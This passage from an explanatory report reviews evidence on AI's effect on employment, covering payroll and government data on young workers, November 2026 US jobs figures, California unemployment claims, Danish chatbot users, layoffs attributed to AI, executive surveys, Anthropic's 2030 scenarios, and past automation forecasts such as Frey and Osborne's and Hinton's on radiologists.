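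The decline also seems too fast to be the result of automation alone, because few firms can have automated much junior work by early 2023 with the tools of the time. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, because it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them two years later. If those firms overestimated AI, some of the junior jobs could come back.

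### Government hiring records

The ADP sample's main weakness is that it may not represent the country, so government records are especially useful. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the bureau compiles from administrative records that match employees to employers. These records don't list occupations, so Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state by exposure. Hires of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. Over the next ten quarters, employment of this age group fell by 12 percent there but stayed stable in less exposed industries. The pattern appears in most sectors, not only in technology.

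The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured as a share of employment, which had fallen. If a group of firms has 1,000 young workers and hires 300 a year, the rate is 30 percent. If it shrinks to 880 workers and hires 264 a year, the rate is still 30 percent, but 36 fewer people get a job each year.

Tucker's results confirm the direction of the payroll findings in data that do not depend on ADP's clients, but they have some of the same problems. Trends in employment, hiring and departures had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, and changes in interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment. Industry is also a cruder measure of exposure than occupation, since an insurance company employs both claims analysts and cleaners.

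### What the two sides agree on

Neither side finds mass displacement. Frank and colleagues report that unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release is comparable to its level before the pandemic, and *Canaries* finds that overall employment is growing. Both accept that young people have had a harder time entering exposed occupations in recent years and that this began, at least in part, before ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues regard the *Canaries* results as largely compatible with their own, because the gap widens gradually instead of opening in November 2022 and shrinks when the researchers account for education.

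The two papers disagree on why the gap has kept widening since then. *Canaries* suggests that AI may be playing a meaningful part, mainly because the decline is worst where people delegate work to AI and has outlasted the rise in interest rates. Frank and colleagues suspect a weak market for new graduates in general. Both papers describe their findings as descriptive and not proof of a cause. Frank and colleagues add that a decline that began before AI spread doesn't predict the effects of more capable systems.

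To separate the explanations, researchers would need records that link individual workers to their firms' actual use of AI. The firms in the ADP data are anonymous, so researchers cannot yet match them to information about which ones have adopted AI.

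## National statistics: is there mass job loss?

The researchers disagree about AI's effect on young workers, but they agree that it has not caused mass job losses. Figures for the whole American economy support that view, since unemployment is low and has fallen over the past year. But national figures can easily miss losses in small groups, and they count people who lose jobs far better than people who never get one.

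### Unemployment and payrolls in November 2026

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). But employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls in November than in October, although economists had expected them to add about 90,000. The government also lowered its estimate of September's job gain from 60,000 to 3,000 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

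Payrolls and unemployment can fall together because they come from different surveys. Employers report how many jobs they have, while households report who is working and who is looking for work. Someone without a job who stops looking is no longer counted as unemployed. In November, 22,000 more people were in work, but the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) shrank by 178,000, according to *‘Welcome to the new zero’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The number of unemployed people therefore fell by 200,000, enough to lower the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points.

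Much the same happened over the whole year. The labour force shrank by about 1 million, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Since unemployment fell by 0.9 million, the number of people in work hardly changed. The unemployment rate fell because fewer people were looking for jobs.

Ageing and lower immigration explain much of this. The breakeven rate is the number of new jobs needed each month to keep unemployment steady. Lichtenberg cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that put it at about 250,000 at its peak in 2023 and about −3,000 in late 2025, when more unauthorised immigrants were leaving than arriving. Other estimates, of 20,000 to 50,000, are also far below those of a few years ago. A month without job growth, once a warning sign, is now close to normal. Still, some people may have left the labour force because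 they gave up on finding work.

Employers have also been cautious about hiring and dismissing staff, and workers have been reluctant to quit. This suits people who have jobs but is much worse for those who don't. Of the unemployed, 28 percent have been out of work for at least 27 weeks. An economist at the job site Indeed told Lichtenberg that this was the highest share outside a recession since 1950.

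The industries that shrank most in November, leisure and hospitality (31,000 jobs lost) and transport and warehousing (13,000), are not highly exposed to AI. Insurance is an exception, since it is largely office work and its employment has fallen for 13 months in a row.

### What 33 million job losses would look like

About 6.9 million people are unemployed, or 4.0 percent of the labour force, and about 166 million have jobs. The workers Hartley and colleagues surveyed put their risk of losing a job to AI within two years at 20 percent on average. If they are right, about 33 million people will lose a job to AI in that time, nearly five times the number unemployed now.

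Most people who lost these jobs would not stay unemployed. If 33 million losses were spread evenly over two years, about 1.4 million people would lose their jobs each month. The number out of work at any time would be that monthly figure multiplied by the months they need to find another job. The table adds this number to November's unemployment.

| Average time to find another job | Extra people unemployed | Unemployment rate |
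|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.4 million | 4.8% |
| 3 months | 4.1 million | 6.4% |
| 6 months | 8.3 million | 8.8% |
| 12 months | 16.6 million | 13.6% |

The calculation assumes that job losses from AI come on top of the usual ones and that everyone keeps looking for work. For comparison, the unemployment rate peaked at 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

The respondents were looking two years ahead from March 2026, so if the losses came at an even pace, about 11 million people would have lost jobs to AI by November 2026. Even if they had all found new jobs within three months, unemployment would probably be above 6 percent. The actual rate of 4.0 percent makes that pace very unlikely, though the losses could still come later.

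The unemployment rate is far less useful for detecting smaller job losses. In Dixon's survey, 3 percent of employed people said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, which would be about 5 million people nationally, or roughly 120,000 a month. If each of them took three months to find work, about 360,000 would be unemployed at any time, adding only 0.2 points to the national rate. As Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) notes, natural disasters, economic disruptions and seasonal trends also move the rate, so nobody could attribute a 0.2-point increase to AI from the rate alone.

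### Exposed occupations in national data

SIEPR found in Current Population Survey data that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were causing large job losses, unemployment should have risen clearly more in the most exposed fifth.

However, the same rise in percentage points is proportionally larger for workers in exposed occupations, who normally have less unemployment. If their rate rose from 2 to 2.8 percent while another group's rose from 6 to 6.8 percent, their risk would have gone up by 40 percent and the other group's by 13 percent. This may partly explain why Frank and colleagues, who compared risks proportionally, found that exposed workers were losing their usual advantage.

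Researchers at the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, and their co-authors tracked the occupational mix, meaning the share of all workers in each occupation. One way to measure a change in the mix is the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix. If clerks go from 30 to 27 percent of workers, nurses from 20 to 22 and drivers from 50 to 51, that share is 3 percent. The researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the jobs most at risk. In an article for Brookings, they report that the labour market was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

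Those 33 months ended in August 2025, before the release of the models that now lead the benchmarks. The mix also gives little information about who holds the jobs. If a country replaced its junior programmers with senior ones, programmers' share of jobs would not change.

Job advertisements should react sooner than employment, because a firm can stop advertising long before its staff shrinks. In a Liberty Street Economics post, the New York Fed researchers Audoly, Guerin and Topa classed an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.2 on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. They then estimated how far postings for these occupations had moved relative to those for other occupations in each quarter from 2018 to 2025. The gap began to open before ChatGPT's release and stopped growing after 2023, although AI use kept spreading.

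The steady gap in postings is consistent with the widening gap in employment among young workers at ADP's clients, because one lasting cut in hiring can keep reducing employment for years. Suppose a group of firms has 1,000 workers, a fifth of whom leave each year, and yearly hiring drops from 200 to 150 and stays there. Employment falls to 950 after one year, 910 after two and 878 after three.

Audoly and his co-authors conclude that AI may contribute to the hiring slowdown but is not its main cause. They also point out that few people work in highly exposed jobs. Fewer than 10 percent of workers are in occupations with an observed exposure of 0.4 or more, and 40 percent are in occupations with none.

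A less reassuring study of national data is *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025), which used the Current Population Survey and found lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter working hours in occupations where exposure had risen more. To measure exposure, Dominski and Lee had AI models estimate what percentage of each O*NET task AI could do at five stages of its development, from pre-ChatGPT machine learning to agents that carry out whole workflows. The exposure of customer service representatives, for example, rose from about 50 percent with early chatbots to over 80 percent with models that reason step by step.

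Dominski and Lee compared the six months from October 2022 to March 2023 with the same months two years later, which removes seasonal swings. The link between AI exposure and job losses was stronger among men and among workers under 30 or over 50. Occupations that require complex reasoning lost more employment as their exposure rose, while some manual occupations gained. Unemployment rose mostly in the first year, and employment fell in the second.

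A comparison of two periods cannot by itself show whether exposed occupations were already declining, and the New York Fed's data on job postings suggest that they were. Higher interest rates and the end of the technology hiring boom would also have hurt analytical office jobs more than manual ones. The survey's designers did not intend it to represent individual occupations, and some occupations have few respondents. Dominski and Lee dropped the smallest occupations and got similar results with different cut-offs, so sampling noise is a less serious objection than timing.

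### Unemployment claims in California

Unemployment benefit records are better than surveys for studying small groups, because they include everyone who applies. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, sorted new claims in California by the beta score of each person's last occupation. They counted the top quarter of scores, 0.49 and above, as highly exposed.

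Across California, researchers found no surge in unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations. These occupations accounted for 27.8 percent of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3 percent in 2023–2025, an increase that was not statistically significant. The latest figures, from the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), show that people from these occupations filed about 49,800 new claims in October 2026, 1.3 percent fewer than the month before, based on seasonally adjusted three-month averages.

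Hyman and colleagues do find an increase in claims among workers with a bachelor's degree from highly exposed occupations. This group filed roughly 13,000 claims a month when ChatGPT came out, over 22,000 in July 2023 and about 16,000 in May 2026, which is still nearly a quarter above the starting level. But the 3,000 extra claims are only about 6 percent of all highly exposed claims and 2 percent of all claims in the state, so they barely change the statewide total. Highly exposed claims also rose by more than 50 percent in the San Francisco Bay Area and stayed high in professional services, which includes many software developers.

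Claims among these graduates peaked in mid-2023, when few firms could have replaced many people with AI. Hyman and colleagues attribute the initial rise to the labour market's adjustment after the pandemic. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of people claiming benefits began to climb several months before ChatGPT's release. The pandemic explains less well why claims were still high in 2026. One possible reason is that the figures are numbers of claims, not rates, so they would rise if more graduates worked in exposed occupations, even if each one's risk stayed the same. Hyman and colleagues compared highly exposed graduates with graduates in less exposed jobs and still found a lasting increase, but without records of which firms use AI, they can't say how much of it AI caused.

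Researchers tested whether unemployment claims would reveal layoffs linked to AI by examining six large employers that had publicly announced such layoffs in 2024 and 2025. Former employees of the six filed about 100 claims a week before the layoff date, and far more from that week on. Roughly 58 percent of the people who lost their jobs applied for benefits within ten weeks. This is good evidence that mass layoffs show up quickly in the records, but it doesn't show that the records can be used to distinguish AI layoffs from others, because the researchers chose the employers based on company statements and press coverage.

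Unemployment claims leave out the self-employed and people who find work quickly. Hyman and colleagues found no unusual rise in claims among young people from jobs exposed to AI, but young people are less likely to file.

### Danish workers who use chatbots and those who don't

These comparisons of occupations don't show who uses AI. In Denmark, researchers can ask workers whether they use it, and Statistics Denmark can link the answers to the same workers' official pay records. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, legal professionals, journalists, office clerks and teachers. Monthly records of their earnings, hours and occupations run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. The results may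 well apply to the United States, because Danish firms can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones and Danes have taken up AI at a similar rate.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who had used chatbots on the job with those who had not, before and after November 2022:

outcome = worker constant + month effect for similar workers + trend for users + b × (user × after) + error

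"Similar workers" have the same occupation and are alike in age, gender and experience. The trend for users captures the path that chatbot users were already on, so b measures only a departure from it.

Chatbot users earned about 9 percent more than non-users if their employer encouraged them to use AI and 4 percent more if it did not, but these differences existed before chatbots did. After ChatGPT's release, neither earnings nor hours changed, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard got the same result for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said AI saved them more than an hour a day. Among users, 97.7 percent said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

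Employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also moved in line with employment elsewhere, and the estimates again rule out a difference of more than 2 percent. Mass job loss in Denmark by the end of 2024 is therefore implausible, but smaller effects are possible. The 11 occupations account for about a fifth of all hours worked in the country, so a 2 percent drop in them would be a drop of about 0.4 percent overall. In a workforce the size of America's, that would be about 660,000 jobs.

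The decline among young workers in the US ADP records also appears in Denmark. Early-career workers' share of employment in the 11 occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8 percent. However, the share did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a point. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged use, so their adoption explains at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of the fall, or just under a quarter of it. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the wider economy, or firms that froze hiring in anticipation of AI, may account for the rest.

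Hosseini and Lichtinger found the opposite in the United States, where junior employment fell by about 9 percent at firms that advertised for people to build AI into their work. The two studies define adoption very differently. An American firm that recruits AI specialists is probably planning to reorganise its work, while a Danish employer may only have encouraged staff to use a chatbot. The Danish comparison is also fairly weak, because about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots on the job even where the employer did nothing to promote them. With such a small difference in AI use between the two groups, any resulting difference in jobs would also be small.

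The work itself did change in Denmark. About 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some took on new tasks, such as reviewing AI's drafts, and many teachers reported having to detect homework written by AI. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few switched to raise the average. Chatbots may have helped these people into better-paid work, or people who had just changed jobs may have found chatbots especially useful.

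### Pay

AI can hurt workers who keep their jobs if it weakens their position when they negotiate pay. Average hourly earnings in the United States rose by 3 percent in the year to November 2026, while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so an average hour's pay now buys less. But this applies to workers of every kind. With little hiring, fewer people can get a raise by changing employers, whether or not their work is exposed to AI.

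Studies of exposed occupations have not found falling pay. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings in highly exposed American occupations rose after ChatGPT's release. They used a synthetic difference-in-differences design, which weights the less exposed occupations so that their combined earnings path before the release matches that of the exposed ones.

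Average earnings can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a firm has eight senior analysts on $100,000 and two juniors on $50,000, so the average is $90,000. If one junior leaves and the firm does not replace them, the average becomes $850,000 ÷ 9, or about $94,400, an increase of about 5 percent. Higher average earnings in an exposed occupation could therefore mean that AI makes workers more valuable or that there are fewer beginners. The Danish study avoids this problem by following the same people over time, and it found no change in pay.

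### White-collar jobs that never appeared

The largest recent estimate of missing jobs comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million or so it would have if growth had continued at its pace from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by roughly 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

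The 1.5 million shortfall is the gap between actual employment and a projection, so its size depends on the trend assumed. If, even without AI, white-collar employment had grown 0.3 points a year more slowly than before, the projection would be about 2 percent lower after seven years, and the shortfall would be about 0.8 million. Slower growth is quite likely, given the ageing population and lower immigration. But a shortage of workers can't be the whole explanation, because employment in the rest of the economy grew by 4.4 million.

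AI may not fully explain the gap, according to the report, which also cites higher interest rates and the reversal of the pandemic hiring boom. Both also complicate the payroll studies. The report's comparison with the old trend can't separate these causes from AI because it has no comparison group of unexposed white-collar jobs.

They also say that the fall comes from firms hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off. This is plausible, because a fall of 700,000 over three and a half years is about 2 percent of white-collar employment, and many more people than that retire or change careers in that time.

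A decline of this kind would not show up in benefit records, and it would raise the unemployment rate only if the people who missed out on jobs were still looking for work and had found no other job. Low unemployment and few layoffs are therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI is putting millions of people out of work, but only weak evidence against the idea that it is making professional careers harder to enter.

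Evidence on entry-level openings is mixed. The Burning Glass report found that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries with widespread AI use was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, but the share hardly changed across the whole economy. The New York Fed researchers found no shift towards senior roles within highly exposed occupations. They grouped postings by occupation instead of industry. Their data stop in 2025 and so would not show a decline that began or deepened in 2026.

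## Employers and forecasters: layoffs blamed on AI and predictions of mass job loss

Employment statistics show how many jobs disappear, but not why. Employers sometimes give a reason, and technologists and economists predict what will come next. Both groups have a stake in what they say, so their statements are most useful when they can be checked against outcomes.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

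The large technology companies Block, Snap and Atlassian cited AI when announcing layoffs in 2026, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Since 2023, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, has counted the job cuts that US employers announce and attribute to AI.

In November 2026, employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 job cuts, or 28 percent of the 75,321 they announced, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That brought AI-attributed cuts for the year to 142,393, which is 21 percent of all announced cuts and 2.6 times the figure for the same months of 2025. The total since 2023 is 214,218, about 4 percent of the roughly 5 million losses that Dixon's survey of workers would imply. Challenger counts only announced cuts,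 so it misses most small firms, and some workers may wrongly blame AI for their job losses.

The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. It was 38,579 in May but only 1,265 in October, according to CME Group (2026). A single announcement can make most of the difference. Blumenfeld (2026) notes in *Challenger Report* that Procter & Gamble said in November it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. The company named AI among its reasons. It is based in Ohio, where announced cuts jumped to 15,790 that month. If most of those were Procter & Gamble's and Challenger counted them all under AI, this one multi-year plan would account for up to three-quarters of November's AI total. Product supply is largely factories and logistics, so these may not be the professional jobs that worry graduates.

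### AI as a cover for ordinary cuts

Critics suspect many of these firms would have cut the jobs anyway. A company that hired too many people in the pandemic, or whose sales are weak, can tell investors it is modernising. When Amazon cut about 14,000 office jobs in October 2025, its personnel chief pointed to AI in a memo to staff. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AI was not really the reason, at least not yet.

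The totals fit this suspicion. Employers announced 41 percent fewer cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier. Much of that drop came from the federal government, whose efficiency drive accounted for 293,753 of the 2025 cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). Even excluding those, cuts for reasons other than AI fell by about 272,000, while cuts blamed on AI rose by about 88,000. If AI were adding layoffs to the usual ones, the total should have gone up. Employers blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway would produce this pattern, but so would a year in which they had fewer other reasons to cut.

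Some firms also cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI does the work. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) describes layoffs at Oracle that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 of its 162,000 employees as the company spends more on AI data centres. A database administrator laid off for this reason has lost a job because of AI, but the layoff isn't evidence that AI can administer databases.

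Employers also have reasons to keep quiet about AI, since replacing people with software angers staff and customers. Others may cut jobs because they expect AI to take over the work, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect of firms that stopped hiring juniors in 2023. In that case AI did cause the loss, even if the software later disappoints. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, also points out that insurers and makers of consumer products have begun to cite AI and tie it to long-term plans for how the work gets done. Such plans are easier to check than a phrase in a press release. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast both say that a plan must name the work that AI changes.

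The count therefore reflects what employers choose to say in public. It could be too high because firms blame AI for ordinary cuts, or too low because it leaves out vacancies they quietly stop filling.

### What executives expect

Executives have less reason to impress anyone when their individual survey answers stay private. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four surveys. They recruited executives by telephone or from business registers, and did not pay those in the American and British surveys.

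About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 90 percent of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. In the United States, the average effect was a 0.09 percent reduction in employment.

The executives expected more job cuts over the next three years. About 18 percent expected a cut of less than 5 percent at their own firm, 8 percent expected a larger cut, 63 percent expected no effect and the rest expected growth. The researchers counted a small change as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent, so the expected cuts average 0.18 × 2.5 + 0.08 × 7.5 = 1.05 percent across all firms. Subtracting the expected increases leaves an average reduction of about 0.7 percent. American executives expected an average cut of 1.2 percent, which would be about 2 million jobs if applied to all 166 million American workers.

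The average reduction depends on the size assumed for large cuts. If the 8 percent had cuts of 20 percent in mind, the average would be about 1.7 percent. The survey also leaves out any hiring by firms that do not exist yet and the extra spending that higher productivity could bring.

Yotzov and colleagues compared past forecasts with results and found that executives are good at predicting their own firms' employment one year ahead. Forecasting three years ahead is harder when the technology is changing fast, and British executives have already raised their expected cut in employment from 0.8 to 1.4 percent in under a year. In Britain, the largest expected reductions are in wholesale and retail (2 percent) and in hotels and restaurants (1.8 percent), not in the professions. British firms that expected cuts said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which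 fits the payroll evidence. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known prediction of mass job loss in May 2025. He told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent.

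The two numbers are hard to reconcile. In the ADP sample, young workers in the two most exposed quintiles hold roughly 4 percent of the jobs, equivalent to about 7 million nationwide. If half of those jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise by about 2 percentage points, from 4 to 6 percent. "Entry-level" can cover more people than this, but even twice as many losses would raise unemployment only to 8 percent. For the rest of the prediction to come true, many experienced workers would also have to lose their jobs, and so far their employment has grown.

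Halving the number of entry-level jobs in five years would take a decline of about 13 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, the latest rate in ADP's records, the loss over five years would be about 14 percent. The decline could speed up, because AI is improving quickly and firms are still learning to use it.

Amodei's position has moved back and forth. In 2026 he suggested that when AI does most of a job, the 10 percent left to people can expand to fill their time and make them far more productive. A month later he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", according to Fortune (2026). Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, reviewed 18 months of the company's research and found no significant effect on the American labour market yet. Anthropic's commercial interest could bias both its predictions and its usage data in either direction. That does not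 show that Amodei is wrong, but he did not publish a model that others could test.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Anthropic published such a model in September 2026. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) divide workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up 62.4 percent of the total, and all others. In the model, AI affects only the first group's tasks. The researchers calculate outcomes to the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions.

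| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all work tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that is automating | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
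| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Most of the employment result follows from a few multiplications. In the substantial scenario, AI does 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent of all tasks. Three-quarters of that is automation, which removes 9 percent of tasks from people, and new tasks replace a quarter of the loss, leaving a net loss of 6.75 percent. If people had 100 tasks, of which 62.4 were cognitive, they now have 93.25, of which 55.65 are cognitive. The cognitive share of their work falls from 62.4 to 59.7 percent, a relative drop of 4.4 percent, close to the model's 3.9. The same steps give a drop of 22 percent in the extreme scenario, which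 would be more than 20 million jobs.

Most of the displaced workers in the model eventually find work in the other group, where wages rise. How many are unemployed in the meantime depends on how easily workers can switch groups, for example from accountant to electrician. The extreme scenario assumes that searching for a job in the other group is about a quarter as effective as it is today. Unemployment also depends on how fast pay adjusts. If cognitive wages could fall freely, they would drop by more than 42 percent, and 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly moved, 24 percent would be. Korinek and colleagues chose a value in between and say that economists disagree on the right one.

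The researchers estimate that AI could affect 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026 and that people used it for 10 percent of those, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. For the extreme scenario to come true, that share would have to reach 30 percent by 2030, a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. The starting figure is cautious because it relies on observed exposure in late 2025, so the necessary growth may be smaller. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says this scenario would probably require AI that improves itself and very quick adoption.

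The model also assumes a demand elasticity of 0.5 for every kind of cognitive work, well below the value of 1 at which employment holds steady in Bessen's model. Cognitive employment therefore shrinks in every scenario, and the scenarios differ only in how much. Some economists who reviewed the draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data.

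The model leaves out recessions, so it cannot capture further layoffs caused by laid-off workers spending less. It also leaves out advances in robotics, which could threaten the jobs that displaced office workers would move into. The researchers assign no probabilities to the scenarios, and McCrory told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that they are "not predetermined". Running the typical American's expectations about AI through the same model gives results close to the substantial scenario.

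### Expert panels and official projections

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events, when AI would outperform very good professionals (those at the 90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

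These dates offer limited comfort to a paralegal or a programmer. They mark when AI would surpass professionals in every such occupation, so if it surpassed lawyers and accountants in 2030 but psychotherapists only in 2050, the answer would be 2050. An employer can also replace people with AI that is worse than a very good professional if it is cheap enough. But the panel's answers conflict with the idea that nearly all office work will be automated by 2030.

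The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects much less disruption. It projects that total employment will grow by about 3 percent from 2024 to 2034. It expects slightly slower growth in exposed occupations, so one with an observed exposure of 50 percent would grow 3 percentage points less over the decade than one with none. These projections will hold only if AI spreads through the economy as gradually as earlier technologies did. The bureau's past projections were usually right about which occupations would grow, but Massenkoff and McCrory note that they added little to what a straight line through past trends would have predicted. If AI breaks those trends, the projections will probably be slow to reflect it.

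### The 47 percent forecast

Earlier predictions about automation can help readers judge new ones. In a 2013 study, published in a journal in 2017, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O*NET ratings, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The ratings stood for three things computers did badly: perceiving and handling objects, creative work and social interaction. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and 0.70 or more counted as high risk. The 47 percent is the share of workers in those high-risk occupations. It was an estimate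 of what would become technically possible, and Frey and Osborne did not predict how many jobs would be lost.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn recalculated the risk in 2016, using a survey of workers about their own tasks, and found that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a probability of 98 percent, but only about a quarter of these clerks worked without any teamwork or face-to-face contact. Most jobs in occupations rated "high-risk" included tasks that computers could not do.

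Broady and colleagues, two of them at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared the 2013 probabilities with changes in employment between 2019 and 2024. On average, high-risk occupations shrank by 3 percent and moderate-risk ones by 6 percent, and both did worse than low-risk ones. In line with the predictions, the number of telemarketers fell by 51 percent and switchboard operators by 47 percent, but the number of technical writers, with a probability of 0.89, grew by 9 percent and forklift drivers, at 0.93, by 28 percent. Wages rose in all three groups.

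The check covers only 70 occupations, all from the top and bottom of Microsoft's Copilot ranking. The averages also appear to give every occupation the same weight, whatever its size. The number of fashion and other models rose by 131 percent, and without this tiny occupation, the high-risk group would show an average fall of about 6 percent. The original probabilities may therefore have had some value for ranking occupations. But the first of the two decades is over, and the job losses that many readers inferred from the 47 percent have not happened.

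### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiology seemed easy to automate because the scans are digital and AI could learn from millions of past diagnoses.

Hospitals have hired more radiologists since then. The Mayo Clinic had over 400 in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to the *New York Times*. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, the magazine *Works in Progress* reported. The same article cites a study that found radiologists spend 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also advise other doctors, oversee scans and talk to patients.

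If AI halved the time for reading images, each patient would need 18 percent less of a radiologist's time. Hospitals would still need as many radiologists as before if the number of patients scanned grew by 22 percent (1 ÷ 0.82). An ageing population and cheaper, faster scans can easily produce that growth. Liability also supports demand for radiologists, since a doctor normally has to sign the report.

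Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI has become very good at detecting many conditions. The mistake was to generalize from one task, however central, to the whole job.

### Why this time could differ

The failed predictions concerned programs that did only one task, such as finding lung nodules. A general AI system can also attempt other parts of a radiologist's job, such as writing to the patient's doctor or planning the next day's appointments. Radiologists were protected because they could spend the hours AI freed on other tasks, but workers have fewer other tasks to move to if AI can take on most of their job.

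All three of Frey and Osborne's obstacles have also become smaller. Broady and colleagues describe robots that can recover when they drop an object, and a study in which people found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as human-written ones. In another study, language models answered 82 percent of questions on emotional intelligence tests correctly, compared with 56 percent for people. A high score on such a test doesn't show that a model can calm a furious client, and robots still do little work outside factories and warehouses. But writers and programmers, whom the 2013 study generally considered fairly safe, now have some of the highest exposure scores.

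Earlier automation did not cause lasting unemployment mainly because it also created new work for people, and AI may weaken that effect too. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but replaced only about half from 1987 to 2017. If AI can learn new tasks as fast as firms invent them, that share could fall further. There is no good evidence yet on whether this is happening.

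Low unemployment in late 2026 does not rule out the extreme scenario. The three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027, so one would expect low unemployment now whether AI's effects stay small or the extreme scenario has only just begun.

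## Psychological studies: what expecting to lose a job does to people

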